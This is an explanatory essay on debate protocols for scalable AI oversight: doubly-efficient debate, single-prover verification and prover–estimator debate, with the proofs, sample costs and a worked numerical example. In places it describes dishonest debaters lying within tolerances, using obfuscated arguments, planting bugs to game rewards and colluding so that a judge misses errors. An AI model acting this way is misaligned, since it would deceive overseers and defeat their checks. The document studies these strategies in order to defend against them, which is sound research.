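The proof shows, by working backwards from the last step, that a debate without an abort is equivalent to running M with a slightly altered oracle. At the end, the verdict is the final entry. One step earlier, the coin makes that entry "yes" with A's stated probability p̂, exactly as M would if people answered "yes" to that question with probability p̂. So we can replace the human probability for that question with p̂ and move back another step. Repeating this back to the start replaces every human probability with A's stated one.

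Brown-Cohen and colleagues set d to 150K, rounded up, to keep the two sets of probabilities close together. If every stated probability is within 1/d of the human one, the Lipschitz condition limits the change in the final answer's probability to K/d, which is at most 1/150.

An honest debater estimates each probability to within 1/(8d), and so does the judge at the disputed step. After an abort, the judge rejects A if its own estimate differs from p̂ by 1/(4d) or more. The judge does not reject an honest A, because A's error and the judge's together come to less than 1/(4d). An honest B aborts when its estimate differs from p̂ by at least 1/(2d). A's real error is then at least 3/(8d), so the judge's estimate differs from p̂ by at least 1/(4d) and the judge rejects A.

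A dishonest A can still make small misstatements. B will normally let an error below 3/(8d) pass, and will almost certainly abort and win if the error is 3/(4d) or more. In between, B may do either. Any lie that B lets pass is therefore smaller than 1/d, and the Lipschitz condition limits the combined effect of these lies.

The proof also has to account for the chance that sampling gives a bad estimate. An honest debater takes enough samples to keep that chance to at most 1/(50T) per step, which adds up to at most 1/50 over T steps. The judge's estimate can also be bad with probability 1/50. For a program that outputs "yes" with probability 2/3, this leaves a probability of (2/3 − 1/150) × (49/50)², or about 0.63, above the guaranteed 3/5.

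The argument needs care when a program repeats a question, because a dishonest A could state two slightly different probabilities for it, depending on the earlier coin flips, and no single oracle would match both. Attaching the whole record so far to each question avoids this by making every question new, but K then has to hold for these longer questions and can be larger.

### Twenty million answers

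O(K²) omits a large constant. For K = 1, d is 150, and the judge draws 192 × d² × ln 100 samples at the disputed step, or about 20 million. An honest debater draws 192 × d² × ln(100T) samples at every step that involves a judgement. In a debate with a million steps, that is about 80 million predictions at each such step and up to 80 trillion in total.

| K | Judge's samples at the disputed step | Honest debater's samples per step, T = 1 million | Required accuracy, 1/(8d) |
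|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 million | 80 million | 1 in 1,200 |
| 10 | 2 billion | 8 billion | 1 in 12,000 |
| 100 | 200 billion | 800 billion | 1 in 120,000 |

With these constants, the protocol can require more human judgements than running the program without debate. People could run a million-step program themselves with at most a million judgements, and they would get the right output with probability 2/3, which is better than the 3/5 that the theorem guarantees. For K = 1, debate saves human effort only above about 20 million steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the savings as non-trivial whenever K grows more slowly than the square root of T, which is correct for the growth rates but leaves out the constant.

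The constants were chosen to make the proof work and should not be read as an estimate of what training would require. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound on sampling error, gives the same confidence with a sixth of the samples. Setting d to 15K instead of 150K reduces the number by another factor of 100, and the honest side still wins about 55% of the time. For K = 1, the judge then needs about 33,000 answers, which is 600 times fewer but still a lot of people to ask about one caffeine study.

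The square in K² is harder to remove. An average of N answers typically misses the true probability by about 1/√N, so a judge who has to notice errors of 1/K at a single step needs on the order of K² answers. These answers also have to be independent. Asking the same 50 methodologists 400,000 times each would give a precise estimate of their own views but little information about anyone else's.

Repeating the debate can increase the number of samples the judge needs. Raising a 60% chance of winning to 99% by majority verdict takes around 130 debates. The judge takes samples only in those where B aborts, but a dishonest B could abort every time.

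### The version that a computer checked

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote out the main theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The figures above come from the printed proof. The Lean version has different constants, and the researchers tell readers who are unsure to trust those.

Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, described the result as a fairly simple theorem and a fun exercise. The Lean protocol has its own source of randomness, so the debaters no longer need copies of each other to flip a coin. B decides whether to accept a probability before the coin is flipped, and every player sees the whole record so far.

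According to the code's documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the proof covers correctness, counts only oracle queries as time, and does not cover memory. The formal theorem is slightly stronger than the paper's because it requires the Lipschitz condition only for the question under debate, rather than for every possible question.

The formal version states soundness as the honest B's probability of winning, so completeness and soundness are both 3/5. Irving explained to the mathematician Kevin Buzzard that these numbers are probabilities of success and only need to be above one half.

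A computer-checked proof removes most doubts about the algebra, but it can't establish whether human judgement behaves like the oracle in the theorem, or whether a model can predict that judgement well enough.

### Predicting people to one part in 1,200

In the theorem, an honest debater can query the real oracle any number of times, so the average of the answers approaches the true human probability. A trained model has only its own prediction of what people would say. Suppose 75% of raters would see a flaw in a study, but the model predicts 70%. If it samples its own prediction 80 million times, the average will be extremely close to 70%, because more samples reduce random error but don't correct the five-point mistake in the prediction.

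A language model doesn't need the samples, since it can usually give its probability for "yes" in a single pass. This would eliminate most of the computation in the table but would not make the predictions more accurate. For K = 1, the proof requires every prediction to be within 1/1,200, or 0.083 percentage points, and a five-point mistake is 60 times that limit. A single mistake matters because an opponent that predicts human opinion better can abort at the step where the honest debater is furthest off.

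Checking whether a model meets this standard would require a separate project. On an evenly split question, the average of 360,000 independent answers still has a standard error of 1/1,200.

To see how much of this strictness comes from the proof's choice of constants, suppose that sampling were free and each honest debater's predictions could be off by up to e. The judge would have to tolerate errors of up to e to avoid rejecting an honest A. B's estimate could also be off by e, so B could safely abort only when its estimate differed from A's by more than 2e. A lie of up to 3e could then go unpunished at every step, which could move the final answer by up to 3eK. If a program wrongly says "yes" up to a third of the time, the honest side keeps its advantage only if 3eK is below 1/6, so e must be less than 1/(18K).

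For K = 1, that is about 5.6 percentage points, which seems achievable on many questions. For K = 10, it is about half a point. So 1 in 1,200 is much stricter than the design requires, but the design still needs accuracy on every question, and the accuracy needed grows in proportion to K.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether an approximately correct oracle would be enough. The calculation above suggests that it would be if the oracle is nearly right everywhere and K is small. The harder case is a predictor that is accurate on average but badly wrong in places, as learned predictors tend to be. Average accuracy offers little protection when an opponent can choose to dispute a question the predictor gets wrong.

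If the debaters were copies of one model with the same mistakes, B would accept A's 70%, and the debate would finish using the model's opinions instead of people's. With K = 1 and errors of at most five points, the final probability would still move by no more than five points. But the theorem is stronger than this, because it has to hold even against an opponent who knows better than the honest debater.

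### When most people are wrong

Everything so far takes human opinion as the standard. If 90% of raters misread a statistical test, the "correct" probability in the theorem is 90%, and an honest debater has to predict the misreading. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that random answers only partly address human fallibility, and ask whether debate could also cope with an oracle that is wrong on some questions. A 50–50 split among raters looks the same whether it comes from real randomness or from not knowing enough, and they add in the ICML version of the paper that it might help to separate these two kinds of uncertainty.

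*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, offers a partial remedy. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Before the debate, B picks a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of all questions as unreliable, and it may change people's answers to those questions however it likes. With unlimited computation, A can win exactly when it has an argument that survives any such changes.

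Much depends on what "all questions" means. Suppose ε is 1% and the pool contains a hundred million questions that people ordinarily get. B can mark a million of them, which could include every question relevant to caffeine. Trained debaters might also start asking strange questions that are rare in the ordinary pool and that people tend to get wrong. UK AISI suggests measuring ε on the questions that trained debaters raise. Those questions can be observed, but whether people answer them correctly remains an assumption.

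In the comments on the post, a reader asks how to measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers to compare with. One reply is that larger teams of experts with more time can sometimes produce a better answer to check against. The other is to raise ε until debate stops making progress on useful problems and then lower it a little, which its proposer admits "isn't amazing". It is also unclear how this protocol works when the debaters have limited computation, since a debater could then mark only sets of questions that it can describe efficiently.

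## Verification with one prover instead of two debaters

Brown-Cohen and colleagues modelled doubly-efficient debate on older work in which a single machine, the prover, convinces a weaker one that it has carried out a computation correctly. The prover has no opponent. If this approach also worked for AI systems, there would be no need to train an opponent or worry about how well it plays. The approach works for ordinary software, but human judgement is an obstacle to using it for AI systems.

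### Proving that a delegated computation is correct

*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) is motivated by projects such as SETI@home, which send pieces of a huge calculation to volunteers' computers. A dishonest volunteer could send back made-up results. Running every piece again would catch this, but then there would be no reason to use volunteers. The volunteer should therefore send a proof that is much faster to check than the computation was to run, and that does not take an unreasonable amount of work to produce.

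Earlier interactive proofs let a weak verifier check any problem in PSPACE, but the honest prover needed more than polynomial time even for easy problems. Goldwasser and colleagues reduced this to polynomial time. For a circuit with S gates and depth d, the length of its longest path from input to output, the honest prover's time is polynomial in S. The verifier's time is the input length n multiplied by a polynomial in d and log S. The circuit must have a short description because the verifier doesn't have time to read it all. The verifier always accepts a correct claim and accepts a false one at most half the time, however much computation a dishonest prover uses, and 20 repetitions reduce that chance to about one in a million.

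The verifier's time grows with circuit depth, so the method saves the most time on shallow circuits. *Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation* (Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, 2021) covers polynomial-time computations of any depth that use little memory. Its verifier runs in almost linear time, and the number of rounds is constant.

Proofs of this kind turn logic into arithmetic. "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas agree with the logic when x and y are 0 or 1, but they can also be evaluated at other numbers, so the verifier can test the prover's claims at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree one million agree on at most a million points. If the verifier picks its point from a number system with 2⁶¹ elements, a false polynomial passes the test less than once in a trillion tries. A lie about a single step changes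 the polynomial almost everywhere, so the verifier can detect the lie without knowing which step is false.

### Questioning two servers

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed an alternative called refereed delegation, which Li and colleagues mention as earlier work on competing provers. A client sends the same computation to two servers and gets the right answer as long as one of them is honest, even if it doesn't know which. If the answers differ, the servers narrow the disagreement to the first step where their records differ, and the client carries out that step itself.

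This is close to the halving protocol, but in one version the servers send cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of the snapshots, instead of whole snapshots. Finding two snapshots with the same fingerprint is infeasible, so each fingerprint commits a server to one snapshot and avoids the ambiguity that makes other short descriptions unreliable. For the program that keeps 10,000 pages in memory, 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes take up 640 bytes, compared with about 200,000 pages in the halving protocol. The client also needs the few memory cells that the disputed step uses, with evidence that they match the fingerprint. But the guarantee holds only against servers that cannot break the hash.

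Refereed delegation needs no algebra, because the client carries out only one ordinary step. If that step is a question to a person, the client can ask it.

### Where a black box breaks the proof

A single-prover proof cannot avoid this problem as easily. A computer stores the question "is this sentence ambiguous?" as a string of zeros and ones, and a person can answer it. But to test a polynomial at a random point, the verifier would need a person's answer to a question whose first two bits are, for example, 17 and 402, and no such question exists because a bit can only be 0 or 1.

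Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that two well-known theorems in this area become false when the computation can consult a black box. One is IP = PSPACE, the result that a single prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of anything in PSPACE. The other is the PCP theorem, which lets a verifier check a specially encoded solution by reading three random bits of it. A result relativises if it remains true no matter which black box everyone can consult. Chen and colleagues cite the view of UK AISI's alignment team that an interactive proof must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

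A cleverer proof can't solve the problem in general. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved that for some t-step computations that use a random oracle (a black box whose answers are random but fixed), the verifier must ask the oracle on the order of t questions, about as many as it would need to run the computation without help. This is true however many rounds the prover and verifier exchange, and even if a dishonest prover has only polynomial time.

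The program that asks a million questions and reports whether the number of "yes" answers is odd shows why. Suppose the number is even but the prover wants to claim it is odd. The prover picks one question at random, pretends its answer is the opposite of the real one, and otherwise acts as an honest prover would. If the false answer were correct, the claim would be true, so the verifier can detect the lie only by asking that question. A verifier who asks 10,000 of the million questions has about a 1% chance of doing so.

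In a debate, B identifies the false answer and one person decides whether B is right, so a machine searches for the error instead of people.

### Spot checks for programs that tolerate errors

In a paper that appeared at ICML in July 2026, Chen and colleagues looked for conditions under which nobody has to search. They model the computation as a circuit in which ℓ gates each make one query to an oracle. The prover runs in polynomial time. The verifier knows the program but doesn't have enough computing power to run it, and should make far fewer than ℓ queries.

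The main condition Chen and colleagues impose is robustness. A program is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change, with any later questions recomputed from the changed answers. If a million people split 60% to 40%, the majority vote is robust to changes in just under 10% of the answers. The odd-or-even program is not robust at all, since one changed answer reverses the output. Chen and colleagues defend this condition much as Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the Lipschitz condition.

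To change the output of a robust program, a liar has to falsify more than a fraction ε of the answers, and random checks can catch that. Theorem 4.10 does this in four steps:

1. The prover runs the program, lists every question with its answer, and sends a fingerprint of the whole list.
2. Using a cryptographic method published by Joe Kilian in 1992, it proves that it knows a list with this fingerprint, and that the program asks those questions and outputs "yes" when given those answers.
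3. The verifier picks 2/ε random positions, and the prover reveals those entries with evidence that they match the fingerprint.
4. The verifier puts the revealed questions to the oracle and rejects the claim if any answer differs.

If ε is 1%, that means 200 questions, whether the list has a hundred thousand entries or a billion. If more than 1% of the answers are false, the chance that all 200 checks miss them is at most about 13%. Chen and colleagues put the overall chance of accepting a wrong claim at no more than one half, and repetition can reduce it. No person takes part in the second step, because it concerns only how the program uses the answers.

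The fingerprint protects the verifier only from a prover that cannot break the cryptography. Theorems 4.1 and 4.5 hold even against a prover with unlimited computation. If the program fixes all its questions in advance, the verifier needs on the order of σ/ε of them to reduce the chance of error to 2^−σ. If later questions depend on earlier answers through d levels, the verifier needs about d times as many.

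Those levels give a dishonest prover a way to cheat. Many lists of answers differ only slightly from the true one, and a prover that has seen which entries the verifier requests could choose whichever list suits it. Chen and colleagues therefore make the prover send a checksum for each level at the start. The checksums are long enough that at most one list near the true one can match them.

Without cryptography, the verifier's computing time includes a term proportional to ε × ℓ × D, where D is the circuit's depth. If ℓ is a million questions, ε is 1% and D is 1,000, that term is ten million, before constants and logarithmic factors. The protocol would still reduce the number of human answers needed but might save little machine time.

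### An oracle that is a polynomial

Theorem 5.4 does not require robustness, but it requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial that the verifier can query at any point, including points that don't correspond to a real question. The prover encodes its questions in one polynomial and the answers in another. The verifier picks a random point, obtains the values of both polynomials there, and checks them with a single oracle query. This works even for the odd-or-even program. It assumes that a lattice problem called short integer solution is hard.

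Human judgement does not meet this condition. Chen and colleagues have in mind a database, such as the web, which a standard construction extends to a polynomial. But the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every entry in the database, so someone the verifier trusts would have to compute it. Chen and colleagues describe their result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

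### What an opponent adds, and what it costs

The table compares these protocols with the two main forms of doubly-efficient debate. The single-prover rows omit logarithms, the length of a question and the cryptographic security parameter.

| Protocol | Honest side's time | Judge's time | Questions to the oracle | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate over a transcript | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | at most 1 | fixed answers; an honest opponent |
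| Debate with noisy judgements | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) | K-Lipschitz program; an honest opponent |
| One prover, with cryptography | polynomial in circuit size | n + 1/ε | 2/ε | fixed answers; ε-robust program; a secure hash |
| One prover, without cryptography | polynomial in circuit size | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σd/ε | fixed answers; ε-robust program |
| One prover, low-degree oracle | polynomial in circuit size | n | 1 | polynomial oracle; a hard lattice problem |

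Two polynomial bounds on the honest side's computation can differ greatly. When T is a million steps, T log T is about 20 million. If a prover's time grew with the square of the circuit's size, a circuit with a million gates would take a trillion steps.

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority, could make many tasks robust. That helps with unreliable people but not with a program whose output depends on every judgement. Suppose the odd-or-even program puts each of its million questions to 101 people, who all agree. Changing 51 of the 101 million answers would reverse one majority, so ε is about one in two million, and the verifier needs about four million answers, compared with a million if it asked each question once. No general method can do much better, because a method that did could be combined with Theorem 4.10 to contradict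 the result of Barbara and colleagues.

An opponent can also make the honest side's task harder. Even if an honest model mispredicts only one human answer in a million, a strong opponent will find any mistake in its transcript. The same model, as a single prover facing 200 random checks, passes all of them 99.98% of the time because no opponent is searching for its mistakes.

This advantage disappears as predictions get worse. A prover that is right 99% of the time passes all 200 checks only 13% of the time. The verifier could allow a few failures, but it could then tell an honest prover from a dishonest one only if honest mistakes are clearly rarer than ε.

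Robustness also treats every answer as equally important. Suppose a conclusion requires one key trial to be valid and most of 999 other papers to support it. A single false answer about the trial can reverse the output, so the program isn't robust, even if two-thirds of the papers support the conclusion. Li and colleagues allow some answers to be checked more often than others. If at most half the papers support the conclusion but the prover claims two-thirds do, at least a quarter of the papers it counts as supportive are not. Checking the trial one time in five, and otherwise a random paper from those the prover counts as supportive, catches a lie at least a fifth of the time. Li and colleagues show that, for a single step of this kind, robustness is a special case of their condition. Neither framework contains the other, because Chen and colleagues fix the circuit in advance while Li and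 colleagues let a debater split claims as the debate proceeds.

### How far the objection to debate reaches

Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two models with equal computational abilities and the right incentives, and that one of the models must be truthful. They worry most about the truthfulness requirement, because it depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

The objection is strong against the original debate game. Its honest debater may need unlimited computation, and if both debaters have limited computation, equal ability isn't enough to ensure that the honest one wins, because the other can use obfuscated arguments.

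Doubly-efficient debate doesn't require the two debaters to have equal abilities, and its rewards favour truthfulness. But the judge depends on B to point out A's errors. If B hasn't learned to do this in training, or if the two models miss the same kinds of error or cooperate, the judge accepts the error without asking a person about it.

The risk is greatest after training, when Brown-Cohen and colleagues would trust A's output whenever B stays silent. Random checks on a single prover don't depend on anyone's willingness to object. But each use requires new human answers, 200 in the example above, so replacing B with random checks after training would take a lot of human work.

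Relative ability matters more in prover–estimator debate, because the protocol, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, bounds the honest side's computation relative to its opponent's. Li and colleagues add that the strategy that beats a dishonest prover may be harder to learn because it can depend in a complicated way on that prover's strategy. According to AISI, the completeness proof also requires a prover that can estimate probabilities accurately. Each side therefore needs particular abilities, but the two sides don't need to be equally able in general.

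Chen and colleagues' protocols also require a description of the computation, and they leave open how to verify tasks that nobody knows how to describe. A prover could supply a draft contract as part of the input and then prove that it passes an agreed checking procedure, much as A supplies a witness in doubly-efficient debate, but someone would still have to write the whole checking procedure in advance. Prover–estimator debate instead lets the prover break a claim into smaller ones during the debate.

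## Prover–estimator debate, round by round

Prover–estimator debate lets the two sides write out only the part of an argument they dispute. One model, the prover, answers the question and splits its answer into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and the prover picks one to split further. If every claim splits into ten for six levels, the full argument has a million end points, but the prover states only 60 subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the protocol in June 2025. In July 2026 they corrected its main theorem and changed some of the rules.

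### Why the opponent gives probabilities

Earlier recursive debates failed because the honest debater had to choose which claim to attack. Barnes and Christiano observed that, against an obfuscated argument, the honest debater can truthfully say only that any given step has a small chance of being wrong.

In 2024, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explored a way to test whether a dishonest debater knows what it claims to know. In the primality debate, the honest debater would multiply two primes of its own choosing and ask a fresh copy of its opponent which intervals contain a factor of the product. Because the honest debater already knows the factors, it can catch a copy that only pretends to know them. The test works only if the copy can't tell the planted question from a real one, and for some problems nobody can plant questions at all. The post's example is a puzzle based on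 a cryptographic hash, where it is hard to produce even one solved case.

In prover–estimator debate, the honest side can be uncertain and states its uncertainty as a probability. OpenAI's debaters could already state probabilities, and a scoring rule rewarded accurate ones. Unlike in OpenAI's protocol, the side making the argument chooses which part of it to examine in more detail.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a programmer who submits a change with all its logic in one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but a reviewer can't easily say where, and the programmer may not know either. Suppose the programmer splits "this function works" into claims about 50 parts. The reviewer can give each part a 96% chance of working. If faults in different parts are independent, the chance that all 50 work is then only 13%, so the reviewer can doubt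 the function without accusing any particular part. To gain from challenging these estimates, the programmer has to find a part where 96% is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. A programmer who doesn't know where the bugs are can't do that reliably.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that an honest programmer supply enough tests to show that the code probably works, even if the reviewer isn't sure about any single test. An argument that requires all fifty parts of a program to work is fragile, because mild doubts about each part add up to serious doubt about the whole.

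The reviewer needs to know what the programmer knows. If the programmer knew that part 7 was broken and the reviewer did not, the programmer could pick part 7, call the estimate too high and collect the reward. In a reply to a comment on the post, Irving said the design assumes that the two models are similar and that the estimator can see the prover's context or reasoning. A much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator cannot counter.

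The estimator also makes no arguments of its own. A reviewer who knows that the live system runs a different version of a library can only assign a low probability to the claim that the library behaves as documented. This lowers the programmer's reward, but the judge learns the reason only if the programmer chooses to continue the debate on that claim. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, includes the question of whether a better protocol could bring back counterarguments and still avoid obfuscation.

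### What the prover must be able to answer

The theorems apply to questions with a recursive decomposition of width q and depth d. Each claim splits into q subclaims, and this repeats for d levels. The claims at the bottom, called leaves, refer to pieces of an implicit proof, a complete argument that exists in principle but that nobody writes out. The proof has at most q^d pieces, and a person can judge the pieces that any one leaf refers to. Above the leaves, a fixed rule, M_D, computes the answer to each claim from the true-or-false answers to its q subclaims.

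Any computation that people can check step by step has a decomposition like this. The implicit proof is the computation's transcript, and each leaf is the claim that one step is correct. A claim about a longer stretch is true if both of its halves are correct, so q is 2 and M_D is logical AND. For a million steps, d is 20.

Both sides know M_D in advance, which removes a problem that OpenAI's debaters had, where a liar could make several correct claims that together gave a false impression. Barnes and Christiano added a question to each round about which answer the claims supported, so that the honest side had something to dispute. The theorems assume that no such dispute can arise. In a debate in ordinary language, somebody would have to establish that two passed tests are enough to show that the code works.

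The prover may answer "yes" or "no", whereas in doubly-efficient debate one side always argues for "yes". Both answers must therefore have arguments that people could check. The question "does this draft contain a conflict between two clauses?" meets this condition more easily than "does a better draft exist?", because it is hard to see what a checkable proof of "no" would look like for the second question.

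The theorems also require decompositions to be 𝒜-provable, where 𝒜 is the set of strategies available to the prover, such as all models of a certain size. This means that a single strategy in 𝒜 must give the honest prover the correct answer to the original question, to every claim in the decomposition and to every piece of the implicit proof that a leaf uses. The condition may fail on a small fraction γ of questions.

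The prover has to be able to answer any claim, including those the debate never reaches, because it can't predict where the estimator will go wrong. With ten subclaims per split and six levels, there are 1,111,111 claims, though the prover states only 60 subclaims during the debate.

Splitting "RSA-2048 has no factors" into intervals doesn't meet this condition, since no available prover can say which intervals contain a factor. An honest prover would instead argue that the number is composite because it fails a fast primality test, and would then defend the proof that the test works. If it understands the proof, it can answer questions about every claim in that argument. A dishonest prover doesn't have to meet the condition, and may split its claims into questions that nobody can answer.

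Irving gave a technical reason for insisting on provability. Mathematicians can rewrite a problem in the polynomial form used in single-prover proofs, where many separate values bear on the answer. The answer would then always seem to have plenty of independent evidence, but the debaters might not be able to compute any of it.

### The rules

The debate starts at the top level, k = d, and works down to the leaves at k = 0. The game is zero-sum, and the stability parameter ρ sets the size of the rewards. If the subclaims' probabilities are each wrong by at most ε, the probability they imply for the parent claim is wrong by at most ρε.

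1. **Opening.** The prover answers "yes" or "no". The estimator gives a probability, p, that the correct answer is "yes". Software then draws a random bit that comes up "yes" with probability p, and the prover earns 1/ρ^(d+1) if the bit matches its answer.
2. **Call.** The prover says whether p is too low, right or too high. This sets a to +1, 0 or −1.
3. **Split.** The prover states q subclaims.
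4. **Joint estimate.** The estimator gives a probability to each of the 2^q ways in which the subclaims could be true or false together.
5. **Consistency reward.** Software draws one of those combinations at random, using the estimator's probabilities. Let z be 1 if M_D makes the parent claim true for that combination, and 0 if not. The prover earns a(z − p)/ρ^k.
6. **Choice.** The prover picks a subclaim. The probability that the joint estimate gives to that subclaim becomes the new p, k goes down by one, and the debate returns to step 2.
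7. **Human check.** At a leaf, the prover makes a final call on p. A copy of the prover that can't see the debate supplies the pieces of the implicit proof that the leaf refers to, and a person judges them. Let h be 1 if they hold up and 0 if not. The prover earns a(h − p).

Until the debate reaches a leaf, the judge only checks the estimator's probabilities against each other. Suppose the estimator gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, and then gives probabilities to the subclaims that imply 90%. A prover who called 20% too low gains from the contradiction, even if nobody knows whether the claim is true. The prover must make that call before it sees the new estimates, so it has to predict whether they will imply a higher or lower probability. If it calls the original estimate "right", it neither gains nor loses.

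The joint estimate matters because subclaims can be correlated. Two tests that run on the same faulty server might each have a 10% chance of being misleading, but the chance that both mislead could be anywhere from zero to 10%. In the 2025 rules, the estimator gave these probabilities one at a time, each conditional on the answers before it. With the whole distribution written out, the prover can find the probability of any subclaim by adding up the probabilities of the combinations in which it is true. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations, and 20 have about a million.

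The copy in step 7 forces the prover to stick to one consistent proof, as cross-examination did in the OpenAI debates. A person has to make only one judgement in the whole debate.

### A debate over a true claim

Suppose an honest prover claims that a change to some software works. The prover has three lines of evidence, any two of which would be enough, so M_D is a majority vote. Each line of evidence rests on three test results, and again any two would be enough. The argument has two levels and nine leaves, and every claim in it is true.

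For a majority of three true subclaims, ρ is 1.5. The majority fails only if at least two subclaims are false. An estimator that gives the majority a 0.8 probability of failing must therefore give the subclaims probabilities of being false that sum to at least 1.6, an average of at least 0.533 each. The largest error among the subclaims is therefore at least the parent's error divided by 1.5.

The rewards are weighted by 1/1.5³ = 0.296 at the opening, 0.444 at the top level, 0.667 at the next level and 1 at the leaf. An honest estimator gives every claim a probability of 1. The random bit then always matches the prover's "yes" and every later reward is zero, so the prover's total is 0.296.

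A dishonest estimator instead gives the root claim a probability of 0.2, which is off by 0.8. The prover then receives its opening reward only a fifth of the time, so that reward averages 0.059. The prover knows the claim is true, so it says 0.2 is too low and presents its three lines of evidence.

The estimator now stays consistent with 0.2 while making its errors as small as it can. It gives each of the three pairs of false subclaims a probability of 0.267, and gives the remaining 0.2 to the case where all three are true. The majority still holds with probability 0.2, so the prover's consistency reward averages zero. But each line of evidence now has a probability of 0.467, an error of 0.533. The prover picks any one of them and calls 0.467 too low. The estimator does the same with the three test results, giving each pair of false results a probability of 0.178. The consistency reward again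 averages zero, and the error for each test result is 0.356.

The prover picks a test result and says its probability of 0.644 is too low. A person checks the result and finds it correct, so the prover receives 1 − 0.644 = 0.356.

| Stage | Weight | Estimator's probability | Error | Prover's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 0.296 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.059 |
| Root claim against three lines of evidence | 0.444 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
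| One line of evidence against three test results | 0.667 | 0.467 | 0.533 | 0 |
| One test result against a person's judgement | 1 | 0.644 | 0.356 | 0.356 |
| Total | | | | 0.415 |

The estimator loses 0.415 on average, compared with 0.296 if it had been honest. Giving up sooner would not have helped. If it admits that all three lines of evidence are sound, it loses 0.444 × 0.8 at the top level. If it waits until the test results, it loses 0.667 × 0.533. Both come to 0.356, the same as at the leaf, because the rewards grow by a factor of 1.5 per level and the error can shrink by at most the same factor.

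Without that growth, the estimator would benefit from lying. If every stage had a weight of 1, it would gain 0.8 at the opening by calling the true claim unlikely and lose only 0.356 at the leaf.

A less careful estimator loses more. Suppose it assigns probability 0.8 to all three lines of evidence being false and 0.2 to all three being true, and treats the test results the same way. Its estimates stay consistent, but its error is still 0.8 when the debate reaches a person, and the prover's average total is 0.859.

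These figures are averages, and an honest prover can still lose points in a single debate against a lying estimator. About 34% of the time, the random draws count against the prover at all three stages before the leaf. The prover then earns nothing at the opening, loses 0.089 and 0.311 in the consistency checks, and gains 0.356 at the end, for a total of −0.044. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the payoff in any one debate is only imperfectly correlated with the truth. The protocol produces a reward for training, and people should not read it as a verdict on a particular question.

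### What the main theorem guarantees

Theorem 6.1 gives a lower bound on an honest prover's reward and an upper bound on a dishonest prover's reward. Let V be the prover's total reward, and let x be a question drawn at random from the training distribution.

For completeness, suppose that the decomposition is 𝒜-provable on all but a fraction γ of questions, and stable with parameter ρ on all but a fraction γ. Then there is a prover in 𝒜 such that, on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of questions,

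E[V] ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1).

This holds against every estimator, however much computation it uses. In the software example, the prover gets the minimum, 0.296, against an honest estimator and more against a dishonest one.

For soundness, take any prover in 𝒜, honest or not, and any margin η above zero. There is an estimator that holds the prover's average reward over all questions to

E[V] < P(the prover's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

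The estimator can be a circuit of size O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²), where n is the length of the question and each gate may call the prover's own strategy. With the weights from the software example, a prover that answers 80% of questions correctly can earn at most 0.237 plus the margin. This half of the theorem doesn't require stability or provability, so it covers obfuscated arguments. The proof constructs probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the truth, so the prover can gain almost nothing by calling them "too high" or "too low".

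Neither completeness nor soundness means much alone, because a protocol that gave every prover a reward of 0.296 would be complete, and one that never gave any reward would be sound. Barnes similarly wrote in the discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that one can always get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She said the problem she had posed in 2020 was how to distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones that are just as long and complicated. She admired the formalisation, but thought it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods.

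The theorem supports her reading, because it separates honest arguments from obfuscated ones only when the honest argument is stable and the prover can answer every part of it. If an honest prover's only argument is a long chain of steps that must all hold, its reward is not guaranteed. Irving seems similarly cautious. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in June 2026, a year after the protocol came out, he said that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments. He added that other methods in which AI systems help supervise themselves could run into the same problem once people can no longer reliably check the work.

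### Why the prover commits first

In the completeness half of Theorem 6.1, one honest prover does well against every estimator. In the soundness half, the estimator is chosen after the prover and can depend on it. This order makes a Stackelberg game the natural setting, because in such a game a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then chooses the best response. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader's strategy gives it the highest payoff, given how the follower will respond.

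An honest prover can commit to its strategy first without losing anything, because its guaranteed reward doesn't depend on what the estimator does. The estimator needs to choose second because its probabilities only have to fool one particular prover, and the proof constructs them by repeatedly testing them against that prover's strategy.

The code review example shows what could go wrong if the reviewer commits first. Suppose it commits to giving every part of a large function a 96% chance of working. The programmer can learn to plant a bug in part 7 every time, pick part 7 and call the estimate too high. If that part goes straight to a person, the programmer earns 0.96 for code it broke on purpose. When the programmer has to commit first, the reviewer can see this habit and lower its estimate for part 7.

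Theorem 6.2 turns the two bounds into a statement about correct answers. It allows approximate equilibria, in which neither side could gain more than a small amount α by changing its strategy. Suppose that the prover answers a fraction w of questions wrongly in such an equilibrium. By soundness, and because the estimator may be up to α short of its best response, the prover earns at most

(1 − w)/ρ^(d+1) + η + α.

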